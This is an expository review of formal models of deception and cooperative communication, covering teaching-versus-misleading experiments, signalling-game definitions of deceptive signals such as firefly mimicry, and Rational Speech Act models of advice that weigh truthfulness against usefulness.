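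Learners facing a misleader could have done better. Every ambiguous view leaves two possible boats, one medium and one of another size. If learners had always bet everything on the boat that wasn't medium, they would have been right for four of the six boats, or 67%, whatever the sender did. The equation at α = −1 favours these guesses.

The teaching pairs also built a shared code, like Lewis's lanterns, with no chance to discuss it. The equation with a fixed exponent doesn't explain this. No view identifies a medium boat, so a pair can do well on those boats only by agreeing on what a view means. In their first three games, 3 of the 15 teachers covered medium boats consistently. In their last three, 12 did, and their learners' guesses about those boats improved. Among the 14 misleaders, the number went from none to one.

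In the second experiment, another 92 students played the same game, but the learners didn't know whether their partner wanted to help. Their accuracy was 0.80 with teachers and 0.46 with misleaders. The learners then rated their partners from −10 (extremely deceptive) to 10 (extremely helpful), and teachers averaged 3.94 while misleaders averaged −2.47. The ambiguous views again produced opposite leanings. These figures come from only 31 of the 46 pairs, because the researchers excluded 15 in which someone, usually the learner, appeared to have misunderstood the instructions. A learner who understood the instructions but was confused by a misleader could easily have been excluded too.

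The model shows how a learner could work out a sender's aim from the data alone. Suppose a learner thinks that α is equally likely to be 1 or −1. For a large boat, a helpful sender (α = 1) shows S?S half the time, and a misleading sender (α = −1) shows it a fifth of the time. Seeing S?S therefore raises the probability that the sender is helpful from 0.5 to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, while seeing SS? lowers it to 0.44. Three S?S views in a row would raise it to 0.94.

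A sender can also be unhelpful out of ignorance. *Epistemic trust* (2012) models learners who infer both how knowledgeable and how helpful an informant is. The model reproduces young children's trust in informants who have been accurate and their distrust of those who mean harm. It also attributes changes between the ages of three and four to a change in how helpful children assume other people are.

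### Hints that may be false

Shafto and colleagues ran their own tests with a *rectangle game*, in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a rectangle that the learner has to draw. Students who played the teacher behaved much as the model predicts. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were near the boundary.

Montague, Navarro and colleagues (2011), in *To catch a liar*, added deceivers to this game. In their version, a former gang member tells an investigator where the gang buried its money, and may label any point falsely. The investigator has five turns per field, and can use each to ask for a hint or to dig at a point and see what is there. Half of the informants were told to help and half to hinder, and the investigators knew only that both were possible. The analysis covered 52 of the 58 pairs.

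The deceivers lied in 41% of their hints, against 6.7% for the helpers, whose false hints were presumably mistakes. The deceivers also gave more hints that were true but nearly useless, with points well outside the rectangle making up 31% of their hints and 10% of the helpers'. The best predictor of an accurate drawing was the share of true hints that marked corners, which had a correlation of −0.63 with the size of the error. The share of lies was a weaker predictor, at 0.40, so withholding useful true hints seems to have done at least as much damage as lying.

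Investigators could expose a lie by digging at the spot named in a hint, but they checked just 28% of the hints from helpers and 29% of those from deceivers, and 19 of the 52 investigators never checked any. They still told the two apart, rating helpers 16.6 on average and deceivers 9.5 on a scale from 1 to 21, where 11 meant no opinion. Ratings tended to be lower when informants revealed few true inside points, as well as when investigators caught lies, so the investigators seem to have judged informants partly by what they chose to reveal.

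### Deceiving with true statements

If lies are riskier than evasions, a deceiver has to decide how much truth to tell. In *Sensitivity to communicative norms when deceiving without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2015) proposed that this decision depends on whether the receiver expects cooperation. They followed this up in 2017 with *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*.

They first asked 96 students what they would say in awkward situations. In one, a man with a history of gambling problems comes home from Las Vegas having lost $2,500 overall, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The students chose the truth 37% of the time, a misleading truth ("I won $2000 playing Poker") 37%, something uninformative 15% and a lie 10%. An uninformative answer can still reveal that the speaker has something to hide.

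The main experiments used treasure maps. A pirate and an explorer see four maps, and only the pirate knows which is genuine. The pirate must reveal some of the true treasure locations. He can choose a helpful hint that rules out every false map, an uninformative one that rules out none, or a misleading one whose points trace the outline of a false map. Some misleading hints also rule out one or two of the other false maps.

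Among 120 students playing the pirate, fewer chose the misleading hint when it ruled out more maps. Their choices did not detectably change when they were told that the explorer had reason to be suspicious because up to five of the six crew members who might be sending the hint were deceivers. In a second experiment, with 76 adults after 22 exclusions, the researchers told the pirates directly whether the explorer believed the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. The pirates misled far more often when the explorer believed it came from a teammate, though the uninformative hint remained the most popular overall.

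The boat game shows why trust matters. Suppose the sender shows SS? when the boat is large. In the first round of reasoning, a learner who expects a very helpful sender, with α = 5, gives the truth a probability of 0.08. This is below the prior of one sixth, so a true view has made the learner's beliefs less accurate. A learner who expects α = −5 gives the truth 0.60 from the same view. In terms of the accuracy identity, the misleader exploits the mismatch between the helpful sender the learner expects and the actual sender.

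To capture this, Ransom and colleagues let the receiver be unsure about the sender's strategy s and infer it together with the truth:

P_receiver(h | d) ∝ Σ_s P_sender(d | h, s) × P(h) × P(s)

A *trusting* receiver thinks the sender is either helpful (α = 1) or careless (α = 0). An *untrusting* one thinks the sender wants to conceal the truth (α = −1) and wrongly believes that the receiver trusts him. A *suspicious* one is unsure which of these attitudes to take. When a hint looks informative, a trusting receiver infers that the sender chose it with care, which makes the false conclusion more convincing. In simulations, the sender's preference for the misleading hint fell as the receiver became less trusting and as the hint ruled out more maps, as in the second experiment.

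The chain of "he thinks that she thinks" has to end somewhere, and *Where the truth lies* (Ransom, 2019) ends it with a sender whose α is 0, because such a sender ignores the receiver. A mismatch in the two sides' assumptions about each other matters little when both want the truth to come out, but when their goals conflict, the right inference depends on which of them knows about the mismatch and whether the other knows that they know. In experiments where people played both roles, one group adjusted to the context and the content of the message, and its members were more likely to mislead as senders and easier to mislead as receivers. A second group was equally cautious in every situation.

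### Learners who expect help

The equation is a better description of people who mislead than of people who know they are being misled. In *Inferring the truth from deception*, Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023) gave about 800 people in each of two experiments the same four clues about a rectangle. They told some that the person choosing the clues wanted to help, some that a computer had picked the points at random, and some that the person wanted them to fail but could not lie. Others had to work out from earlier clues which kind of source they had.

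With a helpful source, the points inside the rectangle should mark its corners, so the learner should draw it tightly around them. With a misleading source, the learner should usually draw a much larger rectangle. In the first experiment, people drew small rectangles whatever the source. In the second, they saw the true rectangle after every other round, which helped a little. Those with helpful sources now matched a positive α closely, but those with misleading sources drew as if α were about 0, which suggests they had stopped trusting the clues but had not learned to interpret them as deceptive.

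Missing the warning does not explain this, since over 80% of those who had been warned of an unhelpful source still described it as unhelpful at the end, compared with only 3% to 5% of people who had a misleading source and no warning. The simulations assumed that all rectangles were equally likely beforehand, but people may expect small ones, which may explain some of the gap between people and the model.

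Alister and colleagues suggested that playing the deceiver might help people handle deception, but reported in *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it* that it didn't. In their latest paper, *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (2026), they conclude that people assume helpful intent until feedback contradicts it, and even then adjust too little. People who had been senders had particular trouble with clues picked at random.

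### What the exponent leaves out

The sender in this equation cares only about how much probability the receiver gives to the truth, but real deceivers usually want something else. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, for example, wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The equation has no term for that goal, so his α would have to change sign from case to case, because he wants the judge to believe the truth about guilty defendants and a falsehood about innocent ones. Ransom and colleagues acknowledge that separate payoffs for sender and receiver could also represent conflicting goals, and say they chose the exponent because it is relatively simple.

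A sender with a negative α also does not aim for any particular false belief. Suppose a house is small and the seller can make either of two remarks. Both would leave the buyer 20% sure that the house is small, but the first would leave the buyer 80% sure that it is medium-sized, and the second 80% sure that it is large. Both remarks have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so a sender with α = −1 is indifferent between them, though any seller would prefer the second. This problem does not show up in the boat game because the hidden tile is either ship or water, which leaves only one possible false belief.

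The equation prevents lying only when α is positive. In that case, data that would rule out the truth have a weight of 0, so a teacher facing a literal learner never lies. When α is negative, the same data have an infinite weight, because 0 raised to a negative power means dividing by zero. If two lies are available, the equation doesn't determine how often the sender would tell each. Alister and colleagues therefore add the condition that a sender with a negative α cannot lie overtly, and the rules of the boat and treasure-map games enforce it.

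One repair is to assume that the receiver never completely rules anything out. Suppose the sender in the boat game could also show one faked picture, after which the learner would still give the large boat a probability of 1%. At α = −1, the fake would have a weight of 100, against a total of 5 for the three honest views, so the sender would use it 95% of the time. The sender would lie more often if the learner trusted the pictures more. The deceivers in Montague and colleagues' game could lie in every hint but did so in 41% of them. Reluctance to lie or fear of being caught might explain the difference, but the equation includes neither.

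## Deceptive signals without intentions, 2010 to 2019

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Unlike the misleaders in the boat game, who wanted their partners to guess wrong, these fireflies presumably don't want to mislead anyone. Philosophers have traditionally defined deception as intentionally causing a false belief, so the fireflies' signals don't count as deceptive unless fireflies have intentions about what other fireflies believe.

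Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signalling evolves, offered a replacement in his 2010 book *Signals*. He wanted a theory that would work where there is no plausible account of mental life, since even bacteria send and receive signals. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis suggest we might also want to speak of deceiving simple machines.

On Skyrms's definition, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any other state. Such a signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. The probabilities can be how often each state holds when the signal appears, so they need not be anyone's beliefs.

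The sender's benefit replaces the intention required by the older definition. Any sender can mislead by accident, but natural selection and learning reinforce signals that benefit the sender, so the benefit can explain why a sender keeps misleading.

### The three-state game

Skyrms's main example has three states and three acts. Fallis and Lewis illustrate it with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers. A female signals her type, and the male then picks a place to mate. The first number in each cell is her payoff and the second is his.

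| State | Act 1: dry land | Act 2: water | Act 3: beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| 2. Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| 3. Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

In the equilibrium that interested Skyrms, terrestrial and amphibious females share one signal and aquatic females use another. A male who receives the shared signal gets a certain payoff of 8 if he goes to the beach, or an average of 5 if he goes to land or water, so he chooses the beach. Every female then gets 10, her maximum payoff.

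Skyrms counts the shared signal as deceptive. When an amphibious female sends it, the probability that she is terrestrial rises from a third to a half. Skyrms decides who benefits by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the male had known her type. The female gets 10 instead of 2, and the male gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms uses a modified version of the game, in which every signal is deceptive in this way, to argue against Immanuel Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible.

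On average, the male does worse in this equilibrium than under full disclosure but better than with no signals. Without signals he would always choose the water and average 6.67, whereas here he averages 8.67 and gains 0.918 bits per encounter. Only in state 2 would he do better without signals. As with the treasury's adviser, the message there improves his beliefs but worsens his decision. The shared signal raises his probability for the true state from a third to a half, but he gets 8 on the beach instead of the 10 he would have got in the water.

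### The shell game

Skyrms called the shared signal a half-truth. Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, replied that it is true. He argued that it means "state 1 or state 2", which is less than the sender knows, and that "to tell half the truth is not to tell a half-truth". Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, likewise classified it as strategic withholding.

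Fallis and Lewis show where the definition goes wrong with a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0), exactly as the male's do when he receives the shared signal. One of the two remaining cups is also empty and its probability has gone up, so finding the third cup empty counts as misinformation by Skyrms's test, even though you have only learned that the ball isn't there.

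The test has other odd results. If state 1 is true, a move from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) counts as misinformation because it makes state 2 more probable. The reverse move also counts because it makes state 3 more probable. So does a further move from (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), although the two forward moves together raise the probability of the true state and lower the probability of both false ones.

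Fallis and Lewis therefore propose that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. They don't choose between the logarithmic score, the Brier score and competing scoring rules, but the empty cup example counts as an improvement in accuracy under all of them. By this standard, neither the shared signal nor the signals in Skyrms's reply to Kant are misleading.

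Fallis and Lewis do find a misleading signal in the same game. Suppose terrestrial females signal "terrestrial" 7/9 of the time and "amphibious" 2/9 of the time, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females have their own signal. After "terrestrial", the male's probabilities are 7/9 for terrestrial, 2/9 for amphibious and 0 for aquatic. He still prefers the beach, which is worth 8 against 7.78 on land. When an amphibious female sends this signal, his probability that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9, which is a loss on every proposed measure. This is an equilibrium, since all the females get 10 and none can do better. Fallis and Lewis call the signal deceptive.

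This example is weaker than they suggest. An amphibious female who signals "amphibious" also gets 10, so she gains nothing by misleading. Fallis and Lewis concede that selection would not make the misleading signal more common, but point out that the signal would not become rarer either. The code as a whole is also more informative than the one with the shared signal (1.08 bits against 0.92) and leads the male to the same places.

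### Benefits that explain nothing

Their second objection is that a sender can pass Skyrms's test for benefit by mistake. This game has only terrestrial and amphibious females, again in equal numbers.

| State | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrestrial | 12, 10 | 0, 0 | 12, 6 |
| 2. Amphibious | 4, 0 | 0, 10 | 12, 6 |

The females have three signals:

| State | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
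|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrestrial | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2. Amphibious | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The male's best responses are land, water and the beach, in that order. If an amphibious female sends signal 1, the probability he assigns to her being amphibious falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so he is misled on any measure. She gets 4 and he gets 0. If he had known her type, she would have got 0 and he would have got 10, so she has deceived him by Skyrms's definition.

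But she could have got 12 by sending signal 3, which misleads nobody because it is equally common in both states. Her average payoff as an amphibious female is 4.5, so signal 1 earns less than average. In Skyrms's usual model of evolution, the *replicator dynamics*, a signal that earns less than average in a state becomes rarer there. Her full strategy doesn't explain the signal either. It earns 8.25 on average, which is more than the 6 she would get by always revealing her type but less than the 12 she would get by never revealing anything. So the switch to misleading might have an explanation if the females used to reveal everything, but it looks like a mistake if they used to reveal nothing.

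Fallis and Lewis still require that deception benefit the sender, but they add that the benefit must explain why the sender misleads. They drop the condition that the receiver must lose, partly because people tell white lies for the listener's good and partly because the receiver's loss does not help explain the signal.

Their best example of deception meets the stricter requirement. Each of the three types of female now has its own best mating site, where she and the male both get 10, but the females have only two signals. Terrestrial females use the first, and the other two types share the second. A male who receives the second signal goes to the aquatic site, where an amphibious female gets only 2. If she signals "terrestrial" instead, he goes to the terrestrial site, where she gets 5 and he gets 0. Selection therefore makes the false signal more common. Once amphibious females send it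 2/7 of the time, receiving it lowers the male's probability that the female is amphibious from 1/3 to 2/9. Skyrms's definition excludes this case because she would have got 10 if the male had known her type.

The same example shows a difficulty for the accuracy test. As amphibious females claim to be terrestrial more often, a male who knows the frequencies thinks it more likely that a female making the claim is amphibious. By the logarithmic score, the claim stops being misleading once they make it more than half the time. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors across the states, also penalises the male for putting most of his remaining probability on one wrong answer, so it counts the claim as misleading until they make it about 73% of the time. At 60%, the male's probability for the truth has improved from 0.333 to 0.375, but his Brier score has worsened from 0.667 to 0.781.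 When they always make the claim, neither score counts any of the claims as misleading, though the male still gets 0 from every amphibious female.

### What happens to the firefly

The firefly's case has the same structure. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, a forum post, gives illustrative numbers. Before any flash, a male assigns a probability of 1/3 to a mate being nearby, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. When the first predator copies the mating flash, males still respond as if only mates flash, so a male who sees it lowers his probability of a predator from 1/6 to 0, even though one is there. Once males have adapted to the mimics, a flash means a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3, so a predator's flash doubles the male's probability that a predator is nearby.

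Fallis and Lewis accept the consequence that the mimicry, though deceptive when it began, is not deceptive at equilibrium. By then, like the empty cup, it only rules out the possibility that nobody is there. They call it sneaky instead.

Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, objects that biologists regard such mimicry as a central example of deception. The definition is meant for use in biology, so excluding the animals that prompted it is a shortcoming. Birch adds that scoring rules often disagree and that it is unclear how a biologist could apply one in the field.

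A comment on the forum post suggests that accuracy leaves out how the receiver acts. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to lie north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses give the correct direction, and the rest give the opposite one. The object is to the north, and an unhelpful witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the seeker walks away from the object. Male fireflies approach a predator's flash for a similar reason. The flash raises the probability of both a predator and a mate, but a mate is the more likely of the two.

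### Rare uses and rogue senders

Godfrey-Smith's own proposal fits the firefly better. On this account, some uses of a signal keep senders and receivers using it, while deceptive uses would undermine that practice if they became more common. Males approach flashes because some come from real mates, and they would stop if enough came from predators. In the three-state game, terrestrial and amphibious females support the shared signal equally, so neither deceives.

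Fallis and Lewis test this on the code with the 7/9 and 2/9 frequencies by asking whether the receiver would change its response if a sender used a signal more often in a given state. If amphibious females always signalled "terrestrial", the male would still choose the beach, so Godfrey-Smith's criterion does not class the signal as deceptive, though Fallis and Lewis do. If they signalled "amphibious" more than 8/9 of the time, he would become confident enough to switch to the water, so the criterion classes their accurate signal as deceptive. The second result is more damaging to the criterion because it doesn't depend on agreeing that the "terrestrial" signal deceives anyone.

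Gregory McWhirter's 2016 proposal concerns individual senders who depart from common practice. The receiver knows how senders behave on average but not how this particular sender behaves. A sender *misuses* a signal if the receiver, by assuming average behaviour, assigns too little probability to the true state and too much to some false state. McWhirter counts misuse as deception if it also meets Skyrms's conditions on benefit and harm.

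Fallis and Lewis reply that if everyone adopts the 7/9 code, nobody departs from the average, yet some signals still mislead. They also describe a rogue sender who misuses a signal by being unusually informative. The signal normally moves the receiver's probabilities for three states from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), but the rogue sends it only in states 1 and 2. This counts as misuse because, when state 1 is true, a receiver who knew the rogue's habits would assign it probability 1/2 instead of 2/5. Even so, the signal improves the receiver's belief by raising the probability of the true state from 1/3 to 2/5.

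The dispute is partly about baselines. McWhirter compares the receiver's beliefs with what they would be if it knew the sender, while Fallis and Lewis compare them with the prior. Misuse corresponds to the mismatch term in the accuracy identity. McWhirter's definition is too broad if it counts the informative rogue as deceptive, but it identifies the kind of error that can lower a receiver's average accuracy.

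### A channel with two measures of loss

All these authors ask whether a particular signal, sent in a particular state, is deceptive. In *Deception as Cooperation* (2019), Martínez argued that this question is too narrow, because senders and receivers care about the whole *channel*, meaning the probability of each act in each state given their two strategies.

Martínez borrows from *rate-distortion theory*, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect transmission. It calculates the smallest amount of information that will keep the average loss, or distortion, below a chosen level. Engineers normally use one measure of loss. Following a 1972 suggestion by Richard Blahut about serving two users with different needs, Martínez uses two, one for the sender and one for the receiver. Each is

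loss = (highest payoff − actual payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff).

In Skyrms's three-state game both sides' payoffs run from 0 to 10, so a payoff of 8 is a loss of 0.2. With aquatic females, both sides want the water and neither need lose anything. With the other two types, the beach costs the male 0.2 and the female nothing, while the male's preferred site costs her 0.8 and him nothing. If they use the beach for a fraction t of these encounters, their average losses over all three states are

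D_sender = 2/3 × 0.8 × (1 − t) and D_receiver = 2/3 × 0.2 × t.

At t = 1 the losses are (0, 0.133), which is Skyrms's equilibrium. At t = 0 they are (0.533, 0), which is the male's favourite equilibrium. Every point on the line between them is efficient, meaning that neither side can do better without the other doing worse. At t = 1/2 the losses are (0.267, 0.067). The female averages 7.33 and the male 9.33, so each gives up half the difference between their best and worst efficient outcomes. Other standards of fairness lead to other points, such as t = 0.8, where both losses are 0.107.

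Martínez gives a channel that reaches the midpoint:

| State | Land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Terrestrial | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 2. Amphibious | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3. Aquatic | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest way to implement an even compromise is to use one signal for each place. After the beach signal, the male's probabilities are (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the female is amphibious, the probability he assigns to her true type falls from 0.333 to 0.3. His squared errors add up to 0.667 before the signal and 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 after it, so his Brier accuracy falls by 0.313. His logarithmic and spherical scores also fall. She gets 10 instead of the 2 she would get if he knew her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. The compromise therefore contains a signal that is misleading by Fallis and Lewis's standard and deceptive by Skyrms's.

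Martínez grants that the functional definition, misleadingness plus benefit, captures much of what people mean by deception, but he objects to describing the result as manipulation. He adds that if the female manipulates the male in the equilibrium she prefers, then the male must manipulate her in the one he prefers, where he never goes to the beach.

Comparing Skyrms's equilibrium with the midpoint strengthens the case against using single signals to judge who exploits whom. The male averages 8.67 in Skyrms's equilibrium, which is best for the female and contains no misleading signals by the accuracy test, but 9.33 at the midpoint, which contains one. Someone who judged by the number of misleading signals would wrongly conclude that the male does better in Skyrms's equilibrium.

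However, the compromise does not need a misleading signal. *Comment on "Deception as Cooperation"*, another forum post, describes a sender who sometimes distinguishes states 1 and 2 and sometimes uses a signal that covers both. If terrestrial and amphibious females use each method half the time, and aquatic females have their own signal, the average losses are again (0.267, 0.067), and every signal makes the male's beliefs more accurate. Martínez's version has only the advantage of using slightly less information between states and acts, 0.74 bits instead of 0.79. Fairness to the receiver is therefore compatible with a misleading signal but doesn't explain or excuse it.

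The compromise is also unstable. Martínez notes that only the two ends of the line are equilibria. An amphibious female gets 10 from the beach signal and 2 from the water signal, so she would gain by always sending the beach signal. Something outside the game, such as a designer or a rule, would have to hold her to the agreed frequencies.

Averaging over a whole channel can also hide harm. A male firefly who approaches every flash finds a mate two times out of three, which may well be better than approaching none. But the mates and the predators are different animals with different interests, so the male's gains from the mates' flashes are not concessions by the predators. Martínez's argument works for a sender and receiver who trade gains and losses across states, but much less well for a parasite on other senders' signals. The argument does not refute functional definitions of a deceptive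 signal, but it counts against treating such a signal as proof that the sender is exploiting the receiver.

### Why the receiver responds

Birch's alternative is based on the history of the receiver's response. A signal sent in one state is deceptive if it raises the probability of a different state and thereby triggers behaviour that the receiver has learned or evolved because it is beneficial in that other state. The signal must also belong to a strategy that selection has maintained at least partly because of the response it gets in the actual state. The definition does not require any particular party to gain or lose.

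The firefly's flash is deceptive under Birch's conditions, since males approach flashes because approaching mates benefits them. Skyrms's shared signal is not, because going to the beach gives the male a payoff of 8 in both states, and both states help to explain why he goes there. For the same reason, the beach signal in Martínez's compromise is not deceptive either. Of the cases below, Birch discusses only the firefly, and the other verdicts in his column come from applying his conditions.

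| Signal | Skyrms | Fallis and Lewis | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal shared by states 1 and 2 | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| "Terrestrial" from an amphibious female, 7/9 code | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Signal 1 from an amphibious female, second game | Deceptive | Possibly an accident | Not deceptive |
| False "terrestrial" claim, two-signal game, at 2/7 | Not deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
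| Beach signal in state 2, Martínez's compromise | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Predatory firefly at equilibrium | Deceptive | Not deceptive at first, deceptive in 2021 | Deceptive |

Birch drops the requirement that the sender benefit, so his account can include deception that helps its target. Adult pied babblers, a southern African bird, make a purring call when they feed their young, who learn to associate it with food. After an alarm, adults make the same call with no food to offer. Because of the learned association, the fledglings come towards them and away from the predator, which benefits the fledglings. Birch calls this cooperative deception and leaves open whether it is altruistic, because nobody has shown that the call leaves the adult worse off.

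Other replies restore the idea that a signal can be false. *Propositional content in signals* (Skyrms and Barrett 2019) argues that a signal gets its meaning from contexts in which sender and receiver have a common interest, even if it is mostly used in other contexts. "Wolf" means wolf however often the boy cries it for fun. Likewise, the mating flash means "receptive *Photinus* female", so a predator that sends it is sending a false signal, even if the males' probabilities are perfectly calibrated. In *Animal deception and the content of signals* (2021), Fallis and Lewis also reversed their verdict on mimicry, giving a new account of content on which it does mislead the receiver.

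Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, move further from signalling games. They define a deceptive trait as one whose function is to cause a false representation in the receiver by partly copying something else. This definition covers a stick insect, which looks like a twig but sends no signal. Krstić also prefers a functional definition to one based on signals, because some deception involves no signals. Artiga and Paternotte argue that game theorists tend to look for deception in payoffs and frequencies because their models usually leave out how the receiver represents the world.

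Artiga and Paternotte's definition doesn't require the deceiver to have intentions, but it does require the receiver to have representations, which Skyrms had hoped to do without. Whether bacteria can deceive one another therefore depends on whether they represent anything. Artiga and Paternotte say that bacteria may have some minimal form of cognition, and that if bacteria don't, their signalling only looks like deception.

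## Advice: weighing truth against usefulness, 2012 to 2026

Models of advice give the sender goals and a model of the receiver's beliefs, unlike Skyrms's theory of signals, which he wanted to work for bacteria. An adviser wants the receiver to choose well, but the message that gives the receiver the most accurate beliefs may not lead to the best choice. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* notes that people who are asked the time often round it to the nearest five minutes, but give it exactly to someone setting a watch.

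### Why "blue" means the square

Most of this work uses the *Rational Speech Act* model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set it out in three layers. A literal receiver rules out every state in which the message is false. A sender who has this receiver in mind chooses a message m in state s with probability

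P_sender(m | s) ∝ exp(β × U(m; s)), where U(m; s) = log P_literal(s | m) − C(m).

C is the cost of the message, such as its length, and β is how reliably the sender picks the message with the highest utility U. A strategic receiver applies Bayes' rule to the sender's choice.

Suppose a speaker has one word to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A literal receiver who hears "blue" gives the blue square and the blue circle equal probability, while one who hears "circle" knows it is the blue circle. If β is 1 and no word carries a penalty, a speaker who means the blue circle says "circle" two thirds of the time and "blue" one third. A speaker who means the blue square says "blue" half the time and "square" the other half. A strategic receiver who hears "blue" therefore gives the blue square a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6, because a speaker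 who meant the blue circle would probably have said "circle".

Without the cost term, this is the teaching equation with β in place of a positive helpfulness exponent, so the sender never lies to a literal receiver.

### More things to care about

Real speakers sometimes say false things, often to be nice. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) models what Ann tells Bob about his poem, which deserves between zero and three hearts. The model adds a term for Bob's feelings, equal to the rating he would expect after hearing the remark. "It was amazing" scores well on this term however bad the poem is. Another term rewards Ann for the impression she makes, for instance if Bob concludes that she is trying to be both honest and kind.

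*Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) added the receiver's payoff to the model. In its simulations, the receiver picks one of three objects, each worth the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the sender can state the value of one colour or shape. A sender whose only objective was to give the receiver accurate beliefs always told the truth and earned the receiver 0.54 on average. A sender whose objective was the receiver's payoff told the truth 36% of the time and earned the receiver 1.28. But when the receiver reused the same belief with other sets of objects, the average fell to 0.52, slightly below the truthful sender's average.

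The sender sent false messages partly because it did not consider all nine possible objects. When it did, it told the truth 53% of the time and the average over different sets rose to 0.95. A sender that always picked its best message was truthful every time and reached 1.28. An adviser who cares only about results therefore has a reason to be honest if the receiver will keep using the advice.

The sender may also want something for itself. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) models senders who want to persuade. A receiver who expects this can take weak evidence for a conclusion as a reason to doubt it, because a sender with better evidence would have used that instead.

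Together these terms give a general utility:

U(m; s) = w₁ × information + w₂ × feelings + w₃ × receiver's payoff + w₄ × sender's payoff − C(m).

Information is the logarithm of the probability that the receiver assigns to the true state. The two payoffs depend on the true state and on what the receiver does after receiving the message.

### One manuscript, four motives

A writer asks a freelance editor about a manuscript that deserves two stars out of four. The writer considers all four ratings equally likely. A one-star manuscript needs a professional rewrite, which the editor sells. The writer should revise a two- or three-star manuscript without help, and send a four-star one to publishers as it is. The writer's payoff is 1 for the right action and 0 otherwise, and the editor's is 1 if hired.

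The editor can either write a full report that establishes the rating, with a time penalty of 0.5, or make one of three remarks that carry no penalty. The writer is a literal receiver who gives any claim a 90% chance of being true and divides the other 10% evenly among the ratings the claim excludes.

| Message | Information (bits) | Feelings (expected stars) | Writer's payoff | Editor's payoff | Cost |
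|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report: two stars | −0.15 | 2.07 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "It needs some revision" (two or three stars) | −1.15 | 2.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "It's brilliant" (four stars) | −4.91 | 3.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "It needs a professional rewrite" (one star) | −4.91 | 1.20 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When one weight is 1 and the others are 0, an editor who cares only about information writes the full report, which scores −0.65 after a deduction for the time it takes. One who cares only about the writer's decision says the manuscript needs some revision, because this leads to the same action as the report and takes no time. One who cares only about the writer's feelings calls the manuscript brilliant, and one who cares only about being hired says it needs a professional rewrite. The last two remarks, a white lie and a sales pitch, are equally false and do equal damage to the writer's beliefs and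 decision, so only the editor's weights distinguish them.

A strategic writer would consider why the editor said it. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model a Bayesian receiver that allows for the speaker's self-interest. In this example, suppose the writer thinks the four motives are equally likely and is told that the manuscript needs a professional rewrite. The self-interested editor says this about every manuscript, the kind editor never says it, and the other two say it only about one-star manuscripts. The writer then gives a 50% probability, instead of 90%, to the manuscript being one-star, and the probability that the editor is self-interested rises from 25% to 67%. Hiring the editor is still the writer's best choice, but it would not be if the writer had initially thought self-interest more than 40% likely and the other three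 motives equally likely.

### Mushrooms and tourists

In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) studied how people weigh truth against usefulness, using a task in which a true statement could be useless and a false one useful. Participants played the tour guide in the mushroom game, who can state the value of one feature before the tourist chooses. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, red 0 and blue −2, while spots add 1, a plain surface 0 and stripes −1.

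The fitted model has two terms:

U = λ × usefulness + (1 − λ) × truthfulness.

Usefulness is the expected value of the mushroom the tourist ends up with, and truthfulness is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. This scoring penalizes lying but no longer rules it out.

Suppose a tourist must choose between a red spotted mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a blue striped one worth −3. Picking at random gives an expected value of −0.67. With the level of noise in the tourist's choices from the 2021 simulations, this rises to 0.77 if the guide truthfully says that spots are worth 1, and to 0.99 if the guide falsely says that they are worth 2. The lie helps more because the tourist makes fewer mistakes when the best mushroom seems further ahead. But the gain is so small that a guide who always chose the better of these two messages would lie only if λ were above 0.90.

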